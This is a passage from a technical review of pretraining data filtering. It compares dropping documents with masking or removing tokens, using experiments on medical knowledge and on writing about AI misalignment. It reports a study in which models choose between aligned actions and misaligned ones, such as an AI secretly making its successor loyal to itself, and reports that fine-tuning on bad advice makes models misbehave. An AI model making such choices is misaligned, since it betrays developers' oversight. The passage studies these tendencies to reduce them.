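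The models were the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the unfiltered one started from that project's unfiltered model. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In a typical question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Articles about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook that the team had kept out of the synthetic data. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows results for models that the team had post-trained and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

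| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, aligned examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

On the article questions, filtering alone lowered the rate by 13.8 points, adding aligned examples alone lowered it by 35.5, and doing both lowered it by 40.5. Filtering therefore contributed only 5.0 points beyond the added examples, and only 2.0 after post-training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model with added examples did slightly worse than the unfiltered model with them, at 15.6% against 13.2%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the benefit of filtering is too small to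 justify the effort.

Still, filtering alone produced a substantial fall of 13.8 points, which is evidence that dropping documents can change behaviour as well as knowledge. The word list removed nearly all discussion of AI, including neutral articles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stories about bad AI from the effect of any text about AI. The team also trained only one model per condition. On a personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as manipulativeness. The team thinks the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave and was answering nearly at random.

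The added documents are agentic under the working definition, since each shows an actor with a goal choosing and carrying out an action. The most effective treatment in the experiment therefore added agentic content. Many of these documents show the AI considering the harmful option and then rejecting it. A filter that looks for words about AI near words about harm would probably drop such documents whole. Dropping every document with agentic content would also remove these examples of restraint, which matters if the concern is what a model will tend to do.

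Surprisingly, a model that saw misaligned examples throughout training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did, 20.9% against 33.5%. But when the team added the examples only in mid-training, the rate after post-training was 42.3%. Early exposure may give post-training a clear pattern to correct, though the team doesn't consider the matter settled. Late data also reduced misalignment in the unfiltered base model, where one billion tokens of extra training at the end, half of them aligned examples, cut the rate from 44.7% to 0.9%. A small late addition could therefore undo or exceed the effect of carefully filtering the main corpus.

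It is doubtful how far this carries over to agents. The models only had to choose between two written options on each question, and they were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks. The filter also kept nearly all agentic content unrelated to machines. For example, the villain's forged letter would stay in the corpus, and so would the volunteer's server repair unless it mentioned an AI company.

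### Harmless documents that the filters removed

Tice and colleagues accepted many wrongful removals to miss as little as possible, and say that their word list is probably unsuitable for a production model. The list dropped, for example, a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, with a guest's remark near the end about conflict between humans and another intelligent species.

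The *Deep Ignorance* filter made similar mistakes, even with the classifier on. It dropped an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament because it mentioned the pandemic that cancelled the event, and a report on oil prices because it mentioned a new strain of the virus. Most of what it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was probably harmless, including a thread on protecting compiled software from reverse engineering. A filter for agentic content could make similar mistakes, since much of that content sits alongside other text in help threads.

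Part of the problem lies in the rule that one bad passage condemns a document. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless passage with probability q, and its errors are independent, a harmless document of n passages is lost with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 1%, a document of five passages has a 5% chance of removal, and one of a hundred passages has a 63% chance. Errors in real documents tend to cluster, which would lower the second figure, but long documents are still more likely to be removed.

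An older case shows the same pattern. C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built to train the T5 model, excluded every page containing any word from a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this rule. The rule removed 8% of documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. The paper also found that the rule disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including writing in African American English and discussions of gay and transgender people.

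In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples of web pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified the people named in the text and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The word list from C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but they also tended to remove mentions of women more often.

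These losses are small partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences. The same filters would remove more if they were used to drop whole documents. The two filters they applied to documents were meant to detect quality by comparing each page with a trusted source. One removed between 33% and 45% of mentions, depending on the group, but kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. A general quality filter therefore can't replace one that targets the unwanted text.

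The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%. Agentic content is a newer and less studied category than toxicity, so two teams that each built an agentic filter could easily remove largely different text. A poor result from one filter would then be little evidence about how well the other works.

### Whether filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour

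The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggested that filtering may prevent complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, better than simpler ones, such as offensive text. If so, this is directly relevant to agentic content, which is more a way of behaving than a body of facts.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar contrast between whole fields of science or engineering and simpler tendencies such as toxicity. For knowledge, it cites *Deep Ignorance* and a 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues, who trained small models (up to 500 million parameters) to imitate a larger one on filtered data and found that the missing abilities were hard to restore. For behaviour, it cites two 2025 papers by Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who removed toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, their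 models, all under two billion parameters, were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, both with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers. The paper suggests this is because rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise information, and a model may have to recognise such behaviour before it can learn to avoid it. By contrast, it describes scientific knowledge as precise and drawn from a small part of the corpus, so a model that never saw that part can't reconstruct it.

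This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from different models, filters and attacks, and nobody has filtered a body of knowledge and a behaviour from the same corpus and run the same tests on both. Stephen Casper co-led *Deep Ignorance* and also helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Safety Report, so the update's agreement with that study is probably weaker evidence than an independent group's would be. Filtering can also fail on knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists a study in which it failed on niche scientific topics, so the breadth of the content may matter as much as its type.

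Filtering reduced misaligned choices in the experiment on writing about AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that work on pretraining data can guard against harmful tendencies as well as capabilities. But that work includes adding documents, which had a larger effect than filtering in the experiment. Adding documents also seems to work better for changing behaviour than for suppressing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that adding false biology to the training data, in the hope of confusing the model, gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the weapons questions.

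The effects on behaviour look weakest when tested for durability. Tice and colleagues found that their models kept their tendencies through 728 million tokens of harmless further training. They then fine-tuned the models on subtly bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to make models misbehave far outside those subjects. All of the models did so, including the filtered model and the one that had seen many good examples. None showed resistance comparable to that in the biology experiment.

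Agentic content falls on both sides of the proposed line. The format of a tool call is precise, and most examples of it are in a small, labelled part of the corpus, so filtering might work much as it did for virology. But people describe the skill of pursuing a goal through guesses, checks and corrections in every kind of writing, so it isn't confined to a small set of documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats as open the similar case of hacking skills, which are hard to separate from the skills of defending a network. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that a developer may be unable to predict how well a filter will work before choosing it.

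Some of the difference could come from dropping whole documents, as Anthropic, the *Deep Ignorance* team, and Tice and colleagues all did. This method suits a virology paper, which is about virology throughout, better than a long page where a toxic remark or a repair story takes up only a few lines. A filter that removed only the relevant passages might therefore work better on behaviour than these results suggest.

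## Documents against tokens: the medical-text experiments

Rathi and Radford made the most direct comparison of dropping documents with filtering tokens. They tried to keep medical content out of the training data, and trained otherwise identical models on the same corpus, varying only the filter.

The experiments used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because ordinary web text taught even the largest models too little medicine for a filter to make a measurable difference. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 36 billion tokens for the largest. The forget domain, the material the model should not learn, covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, viruses and the nervous system. The retain domain, the material to keep, included psychology, public health, childcare and biology.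 Biology was most at risk from filtering because it shares so many words with medicine.

The experiments compare one unfiltered model at each size with three filtered ones, which used document dropping, loss masking and removal (replacing tokens with a "hidden" placeholder). If a travel article advises readers to take their malaria tablets with food, the masked model still has the mention of tablets in its context when it predicts "with food", so it can learn that people take them with meals. The removal model has a placeholder instead of that mention, so it has to predict "with food" from an incomplete sentence. Masking therefore keeps the context intact but allows some leakage, which removal prevents by breaking the context.

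### Harmless text in the dropped documents

The document classifier flagged 18% of all documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Across the whole corpus, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, 40% were a tenth medical or less, and 37% were more than a tenth medical.

In a corpus of 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, dropping the 18 flagged documents removes 9,000 medical tokens and 9,000 harmless ones, so precision is 50% and the corpus needlessly loses 9% of its text. At least 19 of the 82 remaining documents are more than a tenth medical (the 37 such documents minus the 18 dropped), so together they hold at least 1,900 medical tokens. Recall is therefore at most 9,000 out of 10,900, or 83%.

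This calculation assumes that all documents are equally long and that the two labelling methods behind the percentages agree. The pages that the C4 word list removed were about three times as long as the ones it kept. If longer pages were also more likely to get a medical label here, the document filter's real loss was larger than calculated.

A token filter removes much less. *DETER* rebuilt Rathi and Radford's token filter for the same corpus, and at the threshold with the best F1 score, the filter hid 9.2% of all tokens. Some of those tokens are harmless too, because the classifier makes mistakes.

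Losing one harmless token for each medical one is a moderate loss. Dropping the rowing-club post would remove four harmless tokens for each agentic one, while dropping an agent transcript would remove almost no harmless text. The medical figures therefore probably understate how much harmless text a document filter would remove from forum threads and stories, and overstate how much it would remove from transcripts.

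### The threshold sweep

A filter that removes less text will do less damage, so a fair comparison has to cover a range of settings. Rathi and Radford set their thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a new 521-million-parameter model at each setting, and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. A good filter gives a high loss on the medical papers and a low loss on the biology papers.

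At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones. Rathi and Radford call this Pareto dominance, meaning that one method can do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Token filtering probably does better because a document filter also removes the harmless text in mixed documents.

However, the choice of test text helped the token filter. The experimenters deleted medical tokens from the biology papers before measuring the loss. A token filter also removes medical phrases from biology articles in the training data, so the resulting model may predict such phrases badly wherever they occur. The measured biology loss doesn't include those errors.

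They also ran a sweep with loss masking alone on models of several sizes. In large enough models, heavier filtering gave a better balance between medical loss and other loss, because a large model can learn ordinary subjects from the remaining text. But heavier filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

### A slowdown of 7,000 times

To make the losses easier to interpret, Rathi and Radford convert them into compute. Let C_f be the compute used to train a filtered model, and L_f its loss on medical text. The unfiltered models of different sizes show how that loss falls as compute grows, approximately

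L = k · C^(−α),

where k and α are constants. This is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. From the line they read off C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the loss L_f. Then

slowdown = C_f / C_b.

(The paper writes the fraction the other way up, as the share of the compute that an unfiltered model would need.)

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering. Compute here grows with roughly the square of model size, because a larger model is also trained on proportionally more text. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one 84 times smaller, with about 22 million. Both filters worked better on larger models, and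 token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size.

The slowdown of 7,000 is less certain than the slowdown of 30. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and took about 1/900 of the compute of the largest, so any ratio above 900 depends on extending the line past the smallest model. Converting loss to compute also magnifies small differences. Under the formula, a slowdown of R means a loss R^α times that of an unfiltered model of the same size. If α were 0.1, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 2.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 30 a loss 1.4 times as high. The token filter would still be well ahead on loss, but not by the factor of more than 200 that separates the two slowdowns.

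Loss can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that has never practised predicting "catheter" may give the word a probability of one in a million wherever it occurs, which adds 13.8 to the loss each time, yet the model could still have some idea of what catheters are for. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, guarded against this when they removed Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. After training, they fitted a correction to the model's output scores so that very low probabilities for the relevant tokens would not exaggerate the loss of ability. Rathi and Radford describe no such correction, though they acknowledge that loss favours masking, which acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens. They treat loss as a rough measure and also test the largest models on questions.

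Filtering also works less well when it starts late. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the loss masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective by the compute measure. A developer who filtered only the mid-training data would remove the labelled agent transcripts, but the model would already have trained on the repair threads and the stories about scheming villains in the main corpus. If agentic skill behaves like medical knowledge, that text would already have had much of its effect.

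### Exams and open questions

Before the multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 general questions to teach them the format. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the licensing questions and on a third set of medical questions. They lost a little accuracy in biology, but none in other sciences or in the humanities.

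These exam scores point in the same direction as the losses, but they can't show how large the gap is. A model scoring near chance has almost no accuracy left to lose, so the scores would be about the same whether the token filter was slightly or vastly better.

Open-ended questions showed a clearer difference between the filters. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the models' answers to common health questions from web searches. According to the paper's main text, the token-filtered models' answers were four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. The chart's caption gives three times for relevance and coherence and up to twenty times for correctness. The main text's figure for correctness is more cautious, but because the two sets of figures differ, only the rough size of the effect is reliable. Document filtering did less damage. On instructions unrelated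 to health, all the models scored about the same, with a very slight fall after filtering in a single run.

The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions. One question was how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly identified contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also identified food but gave the wrong microbes. The masked model attributed botulism to bullying and social media, and the removal model described it as a kind of cell division. Another question was how to treat a clot in an artery. The document-filtered model correctly suggested anticoagulants, while the masked model called the clot an infection. Five questions are too few to measure anything, but the answers fit the view that the document-filtered model had learned some usable medicine from scattered passages in the remaining documents.

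The questions also limit how far the results apply to agentic content. A wrong answer about botulism shows missing knowledge, but an agent that has read few accounts of server repairs might still manage one by combining general knowledge of servers with ordinary reasoning. None of these tests resembles that situation.

### Retraining and the leak through context

If a model's weights are public, anyone can try to restore the knowledge that filtering kept out. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did, using the learning rate that reached this level fastest. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and was then treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to a chosen subject.

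At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as many, and the removal model 13 times as many. Masking was therefore about twice as durable as document filtering, and removal nearly nine times as durable.

The removal model needed more than four times as much retraining text as the masked model, which is the clearest evidence of the leak. The masked model had already learned something from seeing medical tokens as context, while the removal model had to start almost from nothing.

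The experimenters found no clear difference between the two token-level models on the subjects to be kept, even though removal had left many gaps in one model's training text. Medical terms may be a favourable case, because a reader can often follow a sentence with one term missing. An account of a repair is a continuous stretch, and the rest of the post may depend on it. Experiments on other kinds of text show more about the effects of such gaps. Removing agentic content may therefore do more harm to the subjects to be kept, and masking it may let the model learn more of what it was not meant to learn.

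Document dropping seems to resist relearning better on some corpora than on others. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. Restoring its performance on biology took 85 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. That is a ratio of 6.5, while Rathi and Radford found a ratio of 1.5. When Shilov and colleagues also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, restoring performance took 92 million tokens. The models and subjects differ too much for a strict comparison, but an encyclopedia article usually keeps to one subject, so dropping whole articles leaves fewer passages on the removed subject in the corpus. Labelled collections of agent transcripts are more like Wikipedia in this respect than like the general web.

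### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous requests as well as lack the ability to fulfil them. Filtering might make it harder to train a model to decline, because a model that knows nothing about a subject could fail to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones normally, then asking new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

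The removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked model refused them slightly less often. Neither refused general questions notably more often than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model did worst. It refused general questions nearly as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic.

When the experimenters trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a written refusal, the models ranked in the same order, but the document-filtered model no longer refused so many general questions. Its earlier failure therefore depended partly on the form of refusal it was trained to give.

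Rathi and Radford suggest that the removal model learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. It had hardly seen any medical words, so refusing when the words were unfamiliar was an easy rule to learn. The document-filtered model had seen many medical words in the documents that were kept, which would make the distinction less clear. A further test fits this explanation. Small token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious-disease papers.

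If this is the mechanism, the advantage probably won't carry over to most agentic content, which has no vocabulary of its own. Tool calls are a possible exception, because their fixed format could be new to a model whose corpus contained none. A developer might then be able to teach the model to refuse prompts that list tools, but be unable to teach it to refuse agentic tasks described in plain language.

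### What *DETER* found with the same two filters

*DETER* is mainly about a different technique, which periodically trains a model to predict medical text worse during pretraining. But it also compares a document filter with a token filter on FineWeb-Edu, at four model sizes. The document filter removed 20% of all tokens. The token filter replaced 15% of tokens with placeholders for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest.

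The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column is the amount of retraining the token-filtered model needed, divided by the amount the document-filtered model needed.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter | Retraining ratio |
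|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | 1.51 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | 1.50 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | 2.16 |

A rise of 3.04 means the token-filtered model gave a typical token of a correct medical answer about 5% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. With the document filter, the figure was 28%. For biology answers, the figures were 36% with the token filter and 64% with the document filter.

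The token filter did more damage to medicine, as a developer would want, but also more damage to biology. Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering is better on both counts is about filters that do equal damage to medicine, so this result does not directly contradict it. At the largest size, the token filter in *DETER* did more than twice as much damage to medicine as the document filter. Dividing the rise for medicine by the rise for biology gives 3.0 for the token filter and 2.9 for the document filter, and the two ratios are also close at the other sizes. In this comparison, the token filter did not clearly improve the trade-off between the two subjects.

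A document filter would probably have trouble reducing medical performance as much. The one in *DETER* already removed 99% of medical documents, and only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. To reduce medical performance further, it would have to remove documents with less and less medical content, which would increasingly harm performance in biology. *DETER* did not test such a filter, so the table can't be used to confirm or refute this claim.

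The token filter was also set aggressively, hiding 20% of tokens in the largest model's data when hiding 9.2% gave the best F1 score. More than half of the hidden tokens were therefore ones the classifier was less confident about, and many of them may have been biology.

The tests also differ. Unlike Rathi and Radford, *DETER* left medical words in its biology tests. Both teams count human physiology and viruses as medicine, but biology exams cover them too, so some of the damage to biology may be intended. *DETER*'s measure of general ability favors document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's tests favor token filtering. It uses web pages that passed the document filter, which is the kind of text the document-filtered model trained on. That model did slightly better on these pages than the unfiltered one (a loss 0.02 lower), while the token-filtered model did slightly worse (0.06 higher).

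There is no contradiction, but the claim of dominance holds only for biology without the contested words. A developer who wants a model to keep everything near the boundary, including the contested part, should expect some loss there from a token filter. Agentic content has an even wider contested area, since planning a trip or debugging a program is both goal pursuit and an ordinary useful skill.

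The retraining results favor the same approach in both papers, but the advantage is much smaller in *DETER*, at 2.16 times compared with nearly nine in Rathi and Radford's paper. This may be partly because *DETER*'s largest model is smaller, as the advantage generally grew with model size. *DETER*'s document filter was also tuned to miss as little as possible. The *DETER* team trained only one model per condition, so part of the gap could be chance.

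None of this retraining took much data in absolute terms. The largest document-filtered model in *DETER* caught up after 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, and the largest token-filtered model after 0.23 million. The agent transcripts made for *No Second Run* average about 91,000 tokens, so these amounts equal roughly one transcript and two and a half transcripts, respectively.

But at 521 million parameters, when each filtered model had been retrained to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, its loss on medical exam answers was still higher, by 1.54 with the document filter and 2.34 with the token filter. The early gains from retraining may have come mostly from learning vocabulary and style. The retraining figures in both papers could therefore understate how long a model would take to become useful again, and a test of agentic retraining should have the model carry out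 tasks as well as predict transcripts.

In one *DETER* experiment, training models against whole documents worked slightly better than training them against only the medical tokens. On the most medical documents, the whole-document version raised the retraining needed to 3.05 times that of the document filter alone, while two token-level versions raised it to 2.94 and 2.43 times. About 71% of the tokens in those documents were medical, so the token-level versions had little harmless text to leave out. Agent transcripts are at least as concentrated in agentic content.

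### From medical terms to habits

Two smaller pieces of evidence bear on whether the medical results extend to behaviour. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) compared masking, hiding and dropping while fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on code. Of their 11,250 training examples, 10,000 contained an invented private value, such as an account number. Their method flags any stretch of text that another model predicts poorly. To test for leaks, they gave the fine-tuned model about the first three-quarters of each private value and sampled 128 continuations.

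Without protection, the model approximately reproduced 66.3% of the values. Loss masking cut this to 2.3%, and the model solved 66.9% of its coding tasks. Hiding the flagged tokens from the context as well brought no clear improvement, with 4.0% of the values reproduced and 67.7% of the tasks solved. Dropping every example with a flagged token cut reproduction to 2.0%, but the model solved only 28.0% of the tasks because just 293 examples were left and it trained on each about 77 times. Most of these figures come from a single run.

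In the medical experiment, information leaked through the context and weakened masking. That did not happen here, probably because the code around an account number doesn't depend on the number's digits. The steps of a repair do depend on each other, and Tyagi and colleagues warn that a model can still learn from masked text that remains in its context.

They also tried to suppress habits. They gave each of ten invented programmers a harmless quirk, such as adding unnecessary parentheses, and tested whether the model picked it up. Masking surprising tokens cut the share of tasks in which a quirk appeared from 23.6% to 1.3%. Masking the same number of tokens at random cut it to 8.5%. Coding performance did not suffer. A quirk is a way of doing something and consists of ordinary characters, so this is some evidence that token-level masking can work even when the target has no special vocabulary.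 But a pair of parentheses takes up only a few tokens, and a classifier can find it without following a plan across a whole page.

The other evidence, from the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, is less encouraging. The experimenters tried to remove behaviours from a fine-tuning set of 25,000 documents. They estimated how much each document had contributed to a behaviour, removed the top 10%, and fine-tuned again. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random. They filtered by document, so the result doesn't show whether removing passages would have worked better. But it suggests that many documents can each contribute a little to a behaviour. Rathi and Radford propose using similar estimates in pretraining to find text that improves a capability, rather than text that merely concerns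 the subject. For agentic content, such estimates would have to work much better than they did in the post.

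## Finding the passages: token classifiers and their errors

To cut or mask passages, a developer first has to decide whether each token in the corpus belongs to the unwanted material. Text with a label for every token is harder to find than documents labelled by subject, so Rathi and Radford made their own token labels for a sample of text and trained a small classifier to label the rest.

### Labels from inside a larger model

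A language model represents each token, in its context, as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here h is the model's list, b is a constant, and each d is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature. Each f is the strength of that feature for the token, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Because so few features are active at once, many of them come to match something a person can name.

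Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the descriptions as medical or not. After they discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 remained. Some were as broad as "references to health and medical information", while one concerned research on a single drug.

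A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average strength. One feature wasn't enough, because the broad ones also respond to biochemistry and some feature descriptions are unreliable. *DETER* rebuilt the method and required three.

The medical label then spread to any neighboring token on which at least one of the 600 features was active at all, and this step was repeated until no more labels changed. In "insert the catheter", for example, only "catheter" might pass the strict test, but the label could then spread to "the" and "insert". Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

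Wrong descriptions are a serious weakness of the first step. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 random features from an autoencoder for a larger Gemma model. For 155 of them, the texts that most strongly activated the feature had no clear theme, and the published description was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. Rathi and Radford used a different autoencoder and screened its descriptions, so their 600 features were probably much better.

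A method in *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses labels on whole texts to select the features whose activity anywhere in a text best predicts its label. It doesn't need descriptions of the features. This could suit agentic content, where a useful feature's description might mention neither goals nor actions.

Running Gemma and its autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to reproduce the labels. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. Reading in both directions helps because the word that shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term may come later in the sentence. The classifier joins the two models' representations of each token and computes a weighted sum of the result, using weights learned from 8.2 million tokens, half of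 them medical.

### What the F1 scores measure

The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages outside its training data. The same kind of classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 0.812. Rathi and Radford's document classifier, which used the same pair of models as their token classifier, scored 0.941.

The token classifier's score of 0.894 and the document classifier's 0.941 measure agreement with different labels, so the higher score doesn't show that the document classifier is more accurate. The autoencoder labeled the tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the documents. Rathi and Radford say that their token labels contain systematic errors, so a token classifier loses points wherever it is right and the label is wrong.

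F1 also depends on how common the target is. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the target text and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. If half the test text is target text, precision and recall are both 90%, and F1 is 0.90. If only a tenth of it is target text, the classifier makes as many false flags as correct ones, so precision falls to 50% and F1 to 0.64. Agentic passages are probably a small part of ordinary web text, so an F1 score from a balanced test would overstate how well a filter would work there.

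A single F1 score gives limited information about a classifier. *DETER*'s document classifier scored only 0.78 on the same corpus, although it ranked a medical document above a non-medical one about 98% of the time. At the strict threshold the team used to pick training examples for their suppression method, its precision was 94%, but it caught only 51% of medical documents. The team also checked the language model that had labelled their documents against 300 hand-labelled ones, and the model scored 0.89. A developer building an agentic filter should check the labels this way first, since a classifier can score well by reproducing their mistakes.

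### How much labelling errors matter

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by flipping a random share r of their best classifier's labels, from medical to harmless and the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, so the error rate after flipping was

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r.

Flipping one label in ten raises it to about 19%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less and less.

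Randomly flipping labels spreads the missed tokens evenly over the corpus, but real classifiers tend to miss the same kind of passage each time. For example, an agentic filter might catch every tool log but miss every passage about a scheming villain. The flipping experiment can't show what a model would learn from those passages alone.

Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold until little gets through and then trains a large enough model. But the threshold sweep behind this argument used the best classifier at every setting, so it shows only that a good classifier still works at a low threshold. In a separate comparison, they made classifiers of different quality each flag exactly 20% of tokens, and the better classifiers still gave a better balance between loss on medical text and loss on other text.

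Coarse labels did surprisingly little harm. Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these labels agreed slightly less with the autoencoder's labels and made slightly worse filters, with a larger difference in filtering for larger models. The harm was probably small because "the" and "however" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, while "catheter" appears mainly in medical ones, so a classifier can learn which tokens indicate medical content. A developer may therefore not need an autoencoder.

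The experimenters also trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model and used their labels to train stronger ones. The stronger token classifier did better than its weak teacher, but the stronger document classifier did consistently worse than its own. The amount of data may partly explain the difference, because the sample contained millions of tokens but only 128,000 documents. A teacher's random mistakes cancel out better over more examples, though its consistent mistakes would not cancel out.

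### Choosing tokens by their influence

Data attribution is a way to look for the text a model learns an ability from, whatever that text is about. Each training token has a weight that multiplies its term in the pretraining loss. The weight is 1 in ordinary training and 0 under loss masking. A token's influence is the rate at which the finished model's loss on some test would change if the token's weight changed slightly.

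In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this for knowledge about biological weapons. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the kind of papers that the filter had targeted. They then used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run, to estimate how much each token affected the model's loss on questions about biological weapons. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

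That is good evidence that the estimates pick out tokens that matter. But a rise of 0.062 lowers the probability of a typical right answer by only about 6%, so most of the ability evidently survived. The team also compared their selection only with random removal, and a medical-style classifier would have been a harder test.

The methods that need less compute are much less accurate. In a test on GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues retrained the model 400 times on different parts of the data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.18 for TrackStar, the method they consider best suited to very large corpora.

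For agentic content, the test could be how well a model predicts a competent agent's turns. It could also be a judge's score for the model's own attempts at a task, which *Bergson* also supports. An influence score could select "then I restarted it" without anyone defining agency. It might equally select a manual for command-line tools, because training on manuals makes a model a better agent. The developer would still have to decide whether to keep the manual.

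The results for behaviour are conflicting. Jaburi and others, cited by Quirke and colleagues, traced the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause to particular training data. Removing that data worked at least as well as using an established classifier for harmful text. But in the Alignment Forum post on data filtering, removing the most influential documents was mostly no better than removing random ones.

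### Confining a capability to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues accept that some unwanted text will escape the labels, and try to control which weights store what the model learns from it. They reserve a small part of every layer's weights. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

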